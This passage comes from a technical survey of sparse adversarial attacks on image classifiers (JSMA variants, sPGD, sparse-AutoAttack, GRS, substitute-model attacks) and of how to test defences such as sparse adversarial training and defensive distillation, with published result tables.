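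The smoothing, rather than the single step, seems to cause that loss. Adding soft labels and noise to 20-step sTRADES raised its robust accuracy to 65.5% and lowered its clean accuracy to 82.2%, almost the same as the fast version's.

The time saved is a stronger argument for Fast-LS-ℓ₀ on larger images. On ImageNet-100, with a test budget of 200 pixels, it reached 72.4% robust accuracy after 44 hours, compared with 61.2% after 325 hours for sAT and 75.8% after 359 hours for sTRADES. On the small GTSRB images, with a test budget of 12 pixels, Fast-LS-ℓ₀ took 7 minutes and reached 63.2%, about 4 points below sTRADES.

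The choice of network matters at least as much as any of this. Fast-LS-ℓ₀ reached 78.6% on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels with ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional design of about the same size. Even one-step sTRADES without the extras reached 71.0% with ConvNeXt-T, better than any PreAct ResNet-18 model. Swin-T, a transformer, did worse, at 58.9% with Fast-LS-ℓ₀.

### Does training against L∞ or L2 attacks help?

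Many publicly available robust models were trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, and a defender might hope that they also resist sparse attacks without training against them. Zhong and Liu ran sAA on several such CIFAR-10 models of various sizes. The budgets in the first column are those of the training attacks.

| Trained against | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust, 10 pixels | Robust, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
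| Nothing | 1 | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2, 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1, 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 16.8–16.9% |
| PGD₀ (sparse) | 2 per budget | 77.5–90.6% | 13.9–15.1% | 2.4–4.5% |
| sPGD (sTRADES) | 1 per budget | 89.8% | 71.6% | 61.7% |

The L∞ and L2 models have some protection at 10 pixels but lose most of it at 20, where sTRADES leads all of them by at least 47 points.

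This is roughly what one would expect from the budgets. Turning one black pixel fully white changes the image by 1.7 in L2 distance, more than three times the L2 budget, so L2 training never included such a change. L∞ training moved no colour value by more than 0.03. An L1 budget of 12 allows four black pixels to turn white, and the L1 models are the most robust of the three groups at both test budgets.

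The surprising row is PGD₀. Those models trained against a weak sparse attack, and at 10 pixels they did worse than every L∞ and L2 model, even though those had trained against strong attacks that were not sparse.

Models trained on sparse attacks also have trouble with attacks that weren't in their training. Against an attacker who can change one 5×5-pixel patch, the CIFAR-10 sTRADES model had 26.7% robust accuracy, compared with 55.9% for a model trained on such patches.

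Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, are more hopeful and infer that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. They trained nine networks on each of four image collections against attacks whose norm varied at random between L1 and L2. They then tuned each attack until the model's accuracy fell to a third of its normal value, and counted the altered pixels. Attacks near L1 had to alter a larger share of the image than before the training, and on some transformers almost all of it.

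That claim goes somewhat further than the evidence. L1 attacks limit the total change and don't try to minimise the number of pixels changed, so a dedicated sparse attack might have succeeded by changing far fewer. The training mixed L1, L2 and everything between them, so the experiment can't show what L2 training would do alone. It also didn't include L∞. The claim does fit with the L1 models' good results in Zhong and Liu's table.

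### What adversarial training does to saliency maps

L∞ training also changes the derivatives that saliency-map attacks use. Several researchers had noticed that the input gradients of L∞-trained networks look sparser and cleaner, with most of the gradient on the outline of the object. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, October 2026) offered a mathematical explanation.

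The core of it fits in one line. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to feature i. If an attacker can move every feature by up to ε, the best first-order strategy is to push each one in the direction of its derivative's sign, which raises the loss by

max Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ = ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

A model that resists this L∞ attack has to keep Σ|gᵢ| small, and penalties on a sum of absolute values are known to drive most of the terms towards zero. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have an L2 length of 5, but their absolute sums are 7 and 5, so L∞ training favours the sparser one, (5, 0). An L2 attacker gains the same from both, so L2 training favours neither.

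Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-class networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow, and the attack budget and the penalty on large weights shrink together, training converges to a classifier that, among the most accurate ones, has the smallest combination of average absolute gradient and complexity. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training that is identical to the original only for certain losses.

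In their experiments on ordinary networks (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet), training with larger L∞ budgets gave sparser gradients. L2 training also made the gradients smaller on CIFAR-10, but not sparser, as the theory predicts.

The gradients were sparse only in a relative sense, since very few of the derivatives were exactly zero. For a one-hidden-layer network that separates frogs from ships, L∞ training raised the Hoyer sparsity from 0.12 to 0.2, on a scale where 0 means that all the derivatives are the same size and 1 means that only one is non-zero. On an image with 3,072 colour components, a gradient spread evenly over about 2,400 of them would score 0.12, and one spread evenly over about 2,000 would score 0.2. Both counts are far larger than the few dozen components that JSMA looks for.

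A sparser saliency map could make the attacker's job easier. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.9, and ten pixels can each reduce the lead by 0.2. The attacker needs to change five of them. If the same total influence is concentrated in two pixels that can each reduce the lead by 1, changing one is enough. One would still be enough if training had halved the total influence and left only one such pixel. Smaller derivatives alone don't hinder the attacker, because JSMA on logits only ranks features, and dividing the whole Jacobian by ten leaves the ranking unchanged.

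At 10 pixels, the L∞ models were less robust than the L2 models, which is consistent with this worry. But the size of the training budgets could explain the difference just as well, and the L∞ models were still much harder to fool than the undefended one. Lunk and colleagues didn't run any sparse attacks, so their results don't show whether the worry is justified.

There are also reasons to doubt that a cleaner map guides an attacker more accurately. The theory is about very small changes, and derivatives poorly predict the effects of the full-size changes that a saliency-map attack makes, even on defended models. The theory also concerns the gradient for the correct class, whereas JSMA uses the gradients for the other classes too. Lunk and colleagues checked wrong classes on one photograph of a hummingbird, and the maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" also became sparser.

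None of this applies to sAT and sTRADES. By the same first-order reasoning, an attacker who can change only k features gains the most from those with the k largest derivatives, so training against that attacker should penalize gradients concentrated in a few features and spread them out. Whether it does is an open question, because first-order reasoning is least reliable when pixels change as much as they do in these attacks. The nearest thing to evidence is a few pictures from Zhong and Liu, in which the pixels changed by successful attacks on an ImageNet-100 model trained with sAT lay mostly on the animal rather than the background.

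## Testing a defended classifier with full access

The white-box tests of the retrained MNIST networks measured targeted success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that succeed. The white-box tests of sAT and sTRADES instead measured robust accuracy, which is the share of images still classified correctly after every attempt, so one successful attempt is enough for an image to count as broken.

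### From success rates to robust accuracy

New TJSMA attacks succeeded 87.36% of the time against the MNIST network that Combey and colleagues had trained on TJSMA examples. At that rate, attacking 100 correctly labelled images once for each of the nine wrong classes would give about 786 successes and 114 failures. At most 12 of the 100 images could be fully resistant, since each would account for nine failures. There may be none, because the failures could be spread across all 100 images, with one or two each.

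More generally, suppose there are c wrong classes and a share s of the attempts succeed. The share r of images that resist every target then satisfies

1 − c·s ≤ r ≤ 1 − s

and r can't be below zero. Multiplying r by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the robust accuracy. For the TJSMA-trained network, this is somewhere between 0% and about 12.6%, and a stronger attack could push it lower. A tester can get the exact figure from the same runs by recording whether at least one of the nine attempts on each image succeeded.

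### Why results need a curve

Success rates and robust accuracies also depend on the budget. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, ran targeted JSMA on two CIFAR-10 classifiers at several budgets. One was a wide residual network that other researchers had trained against L∞ attacks. The other was a four-layer network with 0.4% as many parameters, trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. The table gives JSMA's success rate on ten source images, with the budget as a share of the 3,072 colour components.

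| Budget | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 33% | 58% | 81% | 86% | 89% |
| Small network with weight decay | 20% | 52% | 69% | 81% | 88% |

The whole curve suggests that the small network makes the attacker change somewhat more components, but that this stops mattering once the attacker can change about 150 of them. A tester who tried only one budget would miss this, because the networks look equally weak at 5% and the small one looks clearly better at 1%.

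Ten images are too few to be sure of even that, because they give only 90 attempts. The gap at 1% comes from about 12 attempts, and one unusually easy image could account for nine of them. When Galloway and colleagues repeated the 1% test with 100 images, the success rates were 28.4% and 26.9%, and most of the gap disappeared. They also included images that the networks already mislabelled. Each of these adds one automatic success, since one of its nine targets is the label the network already gives it.

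Which network is more accurate can also depend on how much of the image is altered. In another test, the researchers swapped randomly chosen colour values within each image. The wide network was more accurate when they swapped few values, but the small one overtook it when they swapped about 11%. With 26% swapped, the small network labelled 63.1% of images correctly, compared with 31.7% for the wide one.

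A tester can plot JSMA's success rate against the budget from a single run at the largest budget by recording how many features each successful attempt changed. This works because the budget only determines when JSMA stops. Attacks such as sPGD search for a set of exactly k pixels, so they need a new run for each k.

Even a full curve over one kind of budget can hide differences between networks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks that limit the sum of all changes, and added a cap on the change to any single colour value. Without the cap, one of these attacks succeeded 96.9% of the time on a CIFAR-10 network and 97.4% on a CIFAR-100 network of the same design. To keep at least 95% of that success, the attack needed a cap of at least 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 network, but only 2/255 on the CIFAR-100 one. The attack therefore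 depended much more on large individual changes on the CIFAR-10 network.

In the same study, trimming a finished attack to fit the limit lowered its success rate by up to 88 percentage points compared with applying the limit at every step. Zhong and Liu similarly report that SparseFool, an attack without a fixed pixel limit, becomes far weaker when its changes are cut to a set number of pixels. A defence can therefore look strong only because the tester trimmed the attack afterwards, so testers must apply the limit while the attack runs.

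### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the best-known case of a saliency-map test giving a misleading result. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), the same year that JSMA appeared, and several of them had also worked on JSMA.

Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

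Fⱼ = exp(Zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(Zₖ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top probability is 0.84 at T = 1 and 0.45 at T = 5. The defender then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities for each one.
3. Train a second network on the same images at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
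4. Set the temperature of the second network back to 1 and use it as the classifier.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a plain label. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to keep the network from becoming overconfident and to make its output change more gradually around each image. They also showed that raising T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian if the logits stay the same. They assumed that this low sensitivity would remain in the weights after T returned to 1, but said this needed more analysis.

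They tested the defence with JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, aiming each image at all nine wrong classes and allowing at most 112 changed features. These are the success rates:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

On MNIST at T = 100, only four of the 900 attempts succeeded, so JSMA fooled the classifier on at most four of the 100 images. Distillation barely affected ordinary accuracy. At T = 20, accuracy was 99.05% on MNIST and 81.39% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.51% and 80.95% without distillation. Distillation also shrank the Jacobian, as intended. Its entries averaged less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in size for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with eight before.

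Papernot and colleagues also reported that the average share of features an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. JSMA was limited to changing 112 features, or 14.29% of an MNIST image, so the higher average probably reflects mainly that limit. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the one-step attack FGSM.

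### Why JSMA failed

In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that distillation had kept JSMA from finding the network's weaknesses but had not removed them.

During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them roughly 100 times larger to produce the same probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for a distilled one.

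When the defender sets T back to 1, the logits stay large. A network that would normally have had logits of 4, 2 and 1 now has about 400, 200 and 100. The second class gets a probability of about exp(−200), or 10⁻⁸⁷, while the smallest positive number the usual 32-bit format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The probability and its derivatives therefore round to zero, which leaves the form of JSMA that works on probabilities with nothing to rank. According to Carlini and Wagner, the original tests used that form.

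The network classifies every image the same way at T = 1 and T = 100, though, because dividing all the logits by 100 leaves the highest one highest. An attacker can therefore divide the logits by 100, compute useful derivatives and find an adversarial example that will also fool the classifier at T = 1.

Carlini and Wagner made this change to JSMA, along with two smaller ones. They scored pixels by α − β instead of the product, and they chose one pixel at a time. On probabilities, β is always −α, so their score is twice the derivative of the target's probability. This is why they lost nothing by dropping the pair search. Against the distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had adjusted the attack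 to beat distillation.

Carlini and Wagner's later L0 attack gave a more accurate measure of how much protection distillation provides. Distillation made the attacker change two or three more pixels on average, and the attack still succeeded every time. For a random target, it changed an average of 19 pixels on the distilled MNIST network and 16 on the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 15 and 13.

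### The 2018 test

An attacker can also avoid the softmax by using the logit form of JSMA. Wiyatno and Xu tested the softmax and logit forms of targeted JSMA, NT-JSMA and M-JSMA on networks distilled at T = 100. They again set no limit on the number of changes and counted only the easiest target in the targeted tests. The table gives the range of success rates across the five attacks of each form.

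| Attacks based on | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.1% | 2.6–2.8% | 4.5–5.0% |
| Logits | 98.7–100% | 95.6–100% | 100% |

On MNIST, four of the five logit attacks succeeded every time, and the fifth, targeted darkening, succeeded 98.7% of the time. The few probability attacks that succeeded on MNIST changed fewer than three pixels on average. The images in those attacks were probably so close to a class boundary that the derivatives of their probabilities hadn't rounded to zero.

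This result contradicts one of Carlini and Wagner's findings, that the logit form of JSMA also failed on distilled networks. They explained that the attack gives too much weight to classes with very low logits and that distillation magnifies the problem. But multiplying all the logits by 100 also multiplies every α and β by 100, so the same pair of pixels still scores highest. Larger logits alone therefore can't explain the failure. The two groups may have used different code or ended up with networks that differed in some other way, but neither paper establishes why their results differ.

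FGSM fails on distilled networks because the derivatives are zero. But Carlini and Wagner note that it still fails after the attacker divides the logits by T, and they say they can't explain why.

### Gradient masking

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a network's derivatives mislead attacks even though adversarial examples still exist. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* likewise notes that distillation "can also be seen as an example" of the technique.

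Testing an attack with no limit on its changes can reveal masking. M-JSMA can brighten and darken pixels, so without a limit it could turn any handwritten digit into a different one. No classifier should resist that, so a success rate of 0.1% must be a failure of the attack. Galloway and colleagues mention a similar check from earlier work, which is to keep increasing the size of an attack until the network's accuracy reaches zero.

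An attack can pass this check without being good, because it may eventually succeed on every image while changing far more pixels than necessary. JSMA does this even on undefended networks.

Nonzero derivatives can also lead an attack to the wrong pixels. On the sAT and sTRADES models, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found negative correlations between the predicted and actual effects of changing a pixel, at −0.29 and −0.13, so the pixels that looked most useful tended to be worse than average. An attack that relies on the gradient will do poorly on these models, and a tester might attribute all of its failures to robustness. The models are partly robust, since attacks that check the actual loss also fail on many images, but a gradient attack alone can't show how robust they are.

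### Adapting the test to the defence

Carlini and Wagner concluded that a designer who shows that existing attacks fail should also find out why they fail and look for an argument that nobody could adapt them to succeed. Distillation did not meet this standard, because JSMA failed against it for a numerical reason that one division could fix.

Wiyatno and Xu left out the version of JSMA that divides by T because they didn't want to assume that the attacker knew about the defence. That is reasonable for measuring how well a standard attack works on an unfamiliar model. A white-box test of a defence should assume that the attacker does know about it, since an attacker who has the parameters can see how large the logits are.

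Adapting a saliency-map attack to test a defense can be fairly simple. If the probabilities are extreme, the tester can switch to logits or rescale them. If the defender trained only on brightened pixels, the tester should also try darkening pixels. If the derivatives point the wrong way, changing the layer or direction may not help, and the tester needs an attack that relies less on derivatives.

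### sparse-AutoAttack

A tester can't always predict how a defence will mislead an attack, so current sparse evaluations use several attacks. Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) combines two versions of sPGD with Sparse-RS and counts an image as robust only if it survives all three. To save time, each attack runs only on the images the earlier ones failed to break. The attack settings are the same for every model, which makes it harder for a defender to choose weak settings, even by accident.

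All three attacks are non-targeted. Zhong and Liu found that, given the same large amount of computation, non-targeted sPGD succeeded on more images than the targeted version. They also left out several features that help the L1, L2 and L∞ versions of AutoAttack, such as adaptive step sizes, because they did not improve sparse attacks.

A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. Zhong and Liu tested one L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 20 pixels. Its robust accuracy was 52.6% under SparseFool, 40.4% under SAIF (another gradient-based sparse attack), and 25.2% under PGD₀. It was only 5.3% under sAA, so testing with SparseFool alone would have given a figure about ten times as high.

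The three attacks in sAA also fool the model on more images together than any one does alone. In a later test on an L2-trained model, they individually left 6.3%, 5.8% and 10.9% of images correctly classified, but only 4.7% were still correctly classified under all three. However, sAA is slow. Zhong and Liu needed about two and a half hours to test 1,000 images on the sTRADES model with one graphics processor.

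### GRS

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), a single attack intended to replace the ensemble. GRS uses the gradient to suggest changes but keeps a change only if it lowers the loss being minimised. Near a class boundary, this loss is the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes.

GRS always has exactly k altered pixels. It starts with k random ones and then repeats these steps:

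1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image.
2. Score each unaltered pixel by how much the gradient predicts it could lower the loss, and each altered pixel by how much it seems to be contributing.
3. Draw a few pixels to add, favouring high scores, and the same number to drop, favouring low ones.
4. Set each colour of an added pixel to 0 or 1, whichever the gradient's sign suggests, and restore the dropped pixels.
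5. Run the classifier on the new image. If the loss is lower, keep the change. Otherwise, undo it and don't propose the same pixels again until a change succeeds or too few other pixels remain.

The score for adding pixel i is

Φᵢ = Σ꜀ max( −gᵢ꜀(1 − xᵢ꜀), gᵢ꜀xᵢ꜀ )

where c runs over the three colours. Suppose a pixel has the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the gradient is (−2, 1, 0.5). Raising red to 1 should lower the loss by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and reducing green and blue to 0 should lower it by 0.5 and 0.45. The pixel's score is 2.55. Like TJSMA, this takes into account how far each value can still move, but GRS can also choose a different direction for each colour.

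GRS rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws pixels at random instead of always taking the highest score. When adding pixels, it makes the probabilities proportional to exp(score/4), so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is only about 1.6 times as likely to be added as an average one. When dropping pixels, it uses exp(score), so the same gap makes a pixel 7.4 times as likely to be dropped. The paper's measurements on ImageNet support giving the scores more weight when dropping pixels, since the gradient was much better at identifying useless altered pixels than useful new ones.

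Checking the loss matters most when the gradient doesn't help the attacker choose pixels. The paper gives an example with 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and an attacker who can change 20 and needs ten of the helpful ones. Without a useful gradient, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that swaps random pixels and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. In tests on the sTRADES model, GRS failed to break 58.0% of images, compared with 87.2% when it accepted every change.

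### Results at 20 pixels

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change 20 pixels. The nine models trained against L∞ and L2 attacks come from RobustBench. Each test used 1,000 or 2,000 images that were not used to tune GRS. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if the model classified it correctly under GRS and under each of the three attacks in sAA.

| Model | sAA | GRS | Both |
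|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained against L∞ attacks | 5.2–8.9% | 3.1–8.5% | 2.6–7.4% |
| Four trained against L2 attacks | 4.7–13.7% | 6.4–11.8% | 3.9–11.1% |
| sAT | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |

Training against sparse attacks still gives a large advantage under the new attack. Under GRS, the nine models trained against other norms had between 3.1% and 11.8% robust accuracy, while sAT had 34.8% and sTRADES had 58.0%.

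On sAT, GRS and sAA were about equally strong. GRS broke 66 images that sAA missed, and sAA broke 58 that GRS missed, a difference that could easily be chance. On sTRADES the counts were 100 and 33, so GRS was clearly stronger. sAA was clearly stronger on one of the L2 models. Comparing the attacks image by image is more sensitive than comparing two percentages, because it leaves out the images that both attacks break or both miss.

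On sTRADES, the gradient ranked single pixels backwards, and its signs predicted the best colours no better than chance. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* doesn't explain why GRS still left 3.4 percentage points fewer images unbroken than Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients.

GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while all three members of sAA, run in full, took 527 to 699 seconds. A defender with enough time is still better off running both, since each breaks images that the other misses. Even the combined figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. When an earlier version of GRS ran for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000, it lowered the robust accuracy of sTRADES to 55.3% on its own.

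That earlier version also provides a curve over budgets:

| Pixels the attacker may change | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One L∞ model | 45.2% | 22.5% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| One L2 model | 59.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| sAT | 71.2% | 57.3% | 45.9% | 34.2% | 19.7% |

sAT's lead over the L2 model grows from 12 points at five pixels to 32 points at 15. The L2 model's lead over the L∞ model shrinks from 14 points to almost nothing across the same table. The value of each defence, including whether sAT is worth the extra training, therefore depends on how many pixels a real attacker could change.

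### What a test with JSMA alone can show

A successful JSMA attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image within that perturbation budget, so the high success rates on the retrained MNIST networks are good evidence that those networks were still weak.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. JSMA may have followed derivatives that were zero or misleading, wasted its budget on pixels it couldn't reset, or moved them in the wrong direction. The tests of GRS don't include JSMA, but they include GreedyPixel, which is similar in some ways. GreedyPixel ranks pixels by the gradient at the original image and changes them one at a time, without revising the order. With 20 pixels, it left between 48% and 69% of images unbroken on the nine L∞ and L2 models, where GRS left at most 11.8%. On an undefended model with ten pixels, it left 36.8%, compared with 0.1% for GRS.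 JSMA recomputes its derivatives every round and would probably do better than GreedyPixel, but these gaps are a good reason not to interpret JSMA's failures as robustness.

JSMA can also rank two networks wrongly. On MNIST, the logit form of targeted brightening changed an average of 52.0 features on networks that Wiyatno and Xu had distilled at T = 1 and 37.1 on those distilled at T = 100, which suggests that defensive distillation made the network easier to fool. Carlini and Wagner's stronger L0 attack suggests the opposite, because it had to change slightly more pixels on their defensively distilled network than on their ordinary one. The two groups tested different networks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the stronger attack is the better guide for a defender choosing between two models.

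JSMA is still useful as a first attack on small images. If it causes an image to be misclassified within the budget, the tester doesn't need to run a slower attack on that image and can run GRS and sAA on the remaining ones. Before combining the results, the tester has to count altered pixels, not colour components.

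## Testing without access to the model

Attacks that don't use a model's parameters are useful even to a defender who has them. These attacks show what the many real attackers who see only a model's answers could do. They can also reveal that a white-box test failed because the derivatives were misleading. An attacker without the parameters can train a substitute model and attack that, or query the target thousands of times and search at random for a harmful change.

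### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the substitute-model attack. Their attacker can submit images and see the labels, but has neither the network nor its training data. The attack goes as follows:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of each image.
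3. Train a substitute on the images and these labels.
4. Use the substitute's Jacobian to make one new image from each image in the set, and add the new images to the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, querying the target only about the new images.
6. Run a white-box attack on the substitute and try the results on the target.

The fourth step is Jacobian-based augmentation. If Sₙ is the set of images after n rounds, the next set is

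Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ { x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x)) : x in Sₙ }

Here y is the label that the target gave x, and ∇F_y(x) is the row of the substitute's Jacobian for that label. The step size λ is usually 0.1. If three pixels have derivatives of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3, the new image is x with the first and third pixels raised by 0.1 and the second lowered by 0.1.

Despite its name, this augmentation differs from the saliency-map attack. It moves every pixel by the same small amount instead of scoring and selecting pixels, and it isn't meant to cause an error. It only produces images for which the target's label should be informative, because the substitute's output is changing there. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

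The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. An attacker who wants to avoid notice can limit this growth with reservoir sampling, which *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also uses. After the first few rounds, the attacker augments only a fixed number of randomly chosen images per round. If the set doubles for three rounds and then grows by 400 images in each of the next seven, the attacker makes 3,600 queries in total.

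Papernot and colleagues tried the attack on a digit classifier that MetaMind had trained and hosted for them. One substitute started from 150 MNIST test images and reached 81.2% accuracy. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad and reached only 67.0%. They attacked both with FGSM, changing every pixel by 0.3. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the examples from the first substitute and 78.72% of those from the second, so the attack worked even with a fairly inaccurate substitute. About 5 points of each figure may be ordinary errors, since the classifier was 94.97% accurate on clean digits.

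The substitute's design mattered more. In tests on a local MNIST network, transfer rates were 61% to 76% for substitutes with convolutional layers and 43% to 54% for those without. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that only the substitute has to be differentiable, so the attack can also work when the target is a decision tree, which has no Jacobian.

### Continuing after the substitute is fooled

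JSMA normally stops as soon as the label changes. This limits the number of pixels changed in a white-box attack. On a substitute model, though, it produces images just past the substitute's class boundary, and these images may not fool the target because its boundary is different.

Suppose the true class leads by 1.8 on the substitute and each altered pixel reduces the lead by 0.5. The substitute gives a wrong label after four pixels. On the target, the lead is 2.2 and the same pixels each reduce it by 0.4, so the true class is still ahead by 0.6 after four pixels. The attacker has to alter two more pixels but can't tell from the substitute when to stop.

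Papernot and colleagues therefore kept JSMA running until it had changed a fixed share of the pixels. On MNIST, the average transfer rate was 14.70% when the attack changed 7.14% of the pixels (about 56) and 55.53% when it changed 28.57% (about 224). Raising each chosen pixel by 0.7 instead of 1 roughly halved the transfer rate.

The higher rate somewhat overstates the threat, because some of the images that fooled the target may no longer have looked like the original digit to a person. In the 2015 Mechanical Turk test, people misread many more digits once more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed. The researchers also found that JSMA and FGSM transferred about equally well when the total change was similar, but JSMA then altered about 40% of the image, so its changes were not sparse.

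### The 2020 traffic-sign test

Combey and colleagues ran the same kind of test with the non-targeted attacks on GTSRB. The target, the undefended classifier from their white-box test, returned only labels, which they used to train a small convolutional substitute with Jacobian-based augmentation. They then attacked test images 1,000 to 2,000, probably because they had used earlier images to start training the substitute, as the 2016 researchers had.

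Each attack changed a fixed share of the 3,072 colour components, from 1% (about 30) to 5% (about 150). The table gives the share of attempts that fooled the substitute, followed by the transfer rate, the share that fooled the target.

| Attack | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT-JSMA, logits | 65.9 / 43.0 | 88.5 / 65.1 | 96.0 / 71.9 |
| NT-WJSMA, logits | 75.4 / 46.5 | 95.5 / 67.2 | 98.7 / 73.6 |
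| NT-TJSMA, logits | 78.6 / 48.2 | 97.7 / 70.2 | 99.9 / 77.9 |
| M-JSMA, logits | 37.0 / 31.8 | 68.9 / 58.8 | 83.5 / 72.7 |
| M-WJSMA, logits | 40.7 / 34.2 | 67.4 / 59.2 | 79.5 / 68.4 |
| NT-JSMA, probabilities | 75.3 / 48.1 | 94.4 / 69.3 | 98.5 / 76.3 |
| NT-WJSMA, probabilities | 77.1 / 44.8 | 95.8 / 64.1 | 99.0 / 71.1 |
| NT-TJSMA, probabilities | 80.1 / 50.3 | 98.6 / 70.7 | 100 / 77.2 |
| M-JSMA, probabilities | 77.0 / 45.4 | 99.0 / 64.5 | 100 / 72.3 |
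| M-WJSMA, probabilities | 77.4 / 43.4 | 99.2 / 65.3 | 100 / 72.1 |

NT-TJSMA, the attack that lowers the true class's score and prioritises features with room to change, transferred best at every budget. At a 5% budget, its logit form fooled the substitute 99.9% of the time and the target 77.9%. At a 1% budget, its probability form fooled the substitute 80.1% of the time and the target 50.3%. The two forms gave such similar results that the choice between them hardly matters.

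M-JSMA, which also chooses the class and direction at each step, lost the advantage over NT-JSMA that it had in the white-box test. With the probability form at 5%, M-JSMA fooled the substitute every time but fooled the target only 72.3% of the time, while NT-JSMA fooled the target 76.3% of the time. This may be because M-JSMA searches more widely for steep derivatives, and some of the steepest may be peculiar to the substitute. The logit results only partly fit this explanation, because the logit form fooled the substitute much less often than the probability form at 5% but transferred just as well. The test also used only one substitute, and the attacks might rank differently with another.

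The attack was much less effective without access to the model. With full access, NT-TJSMA had succeeded on about 97% of images while changing about 16 components on average. Through the substitute, it changed about 120 components in every image at the 4% budget and fooled the undefended target about 75% of the time. That is still a high rate for an attacker who has seen only labels.

### Defended targets

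There is less evidence on defended targets, and most of it comes from FGSM. Papernot and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers on fresh FGSM examples at every step, then attacked each classifier directly and through a substitute. The first two columns give the change to each pixel.

| In training | In the attack | Direct attack succeeds | Attack through a substitute succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
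| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the attacker did better without the parameters, which is a sign of gradient masking. Someone with full access could have trained the same substitute, so the direct attack understated the classifier's weakness.

The researchers used the same one-step attack in training and testing, so their conclusion from the third row, that training against larger changes prevents the black-box attack, is too strong. The deepfake detectors trained on FGSM examples also resisted FGSM but were still vulnerable to PGD.

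Another of their tests is closer to fixed augmentation. They couldn't make new adversarial examples at each training step with Google's prediction service, so they added large batches infrequently. The resulting model mislabelled 8.75% of ordinary digits and 100% of the adversarial examples made on a substitute trained on its outputs. Fixed augmentation may protect a model against examples made on its predecessor, but this result suggests that the protection disappears when the attacker trains a substitute on the new model.

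Defensive distillation didn't stop black-box attacks either. FGSM failed when run directly on distilled MNIST networks, but adversarial examples made on a substitute model fooled them at every distillation temperature tested. The attacker can still see the target's labels, and a substitute trained normally on those labels has usable gradients.

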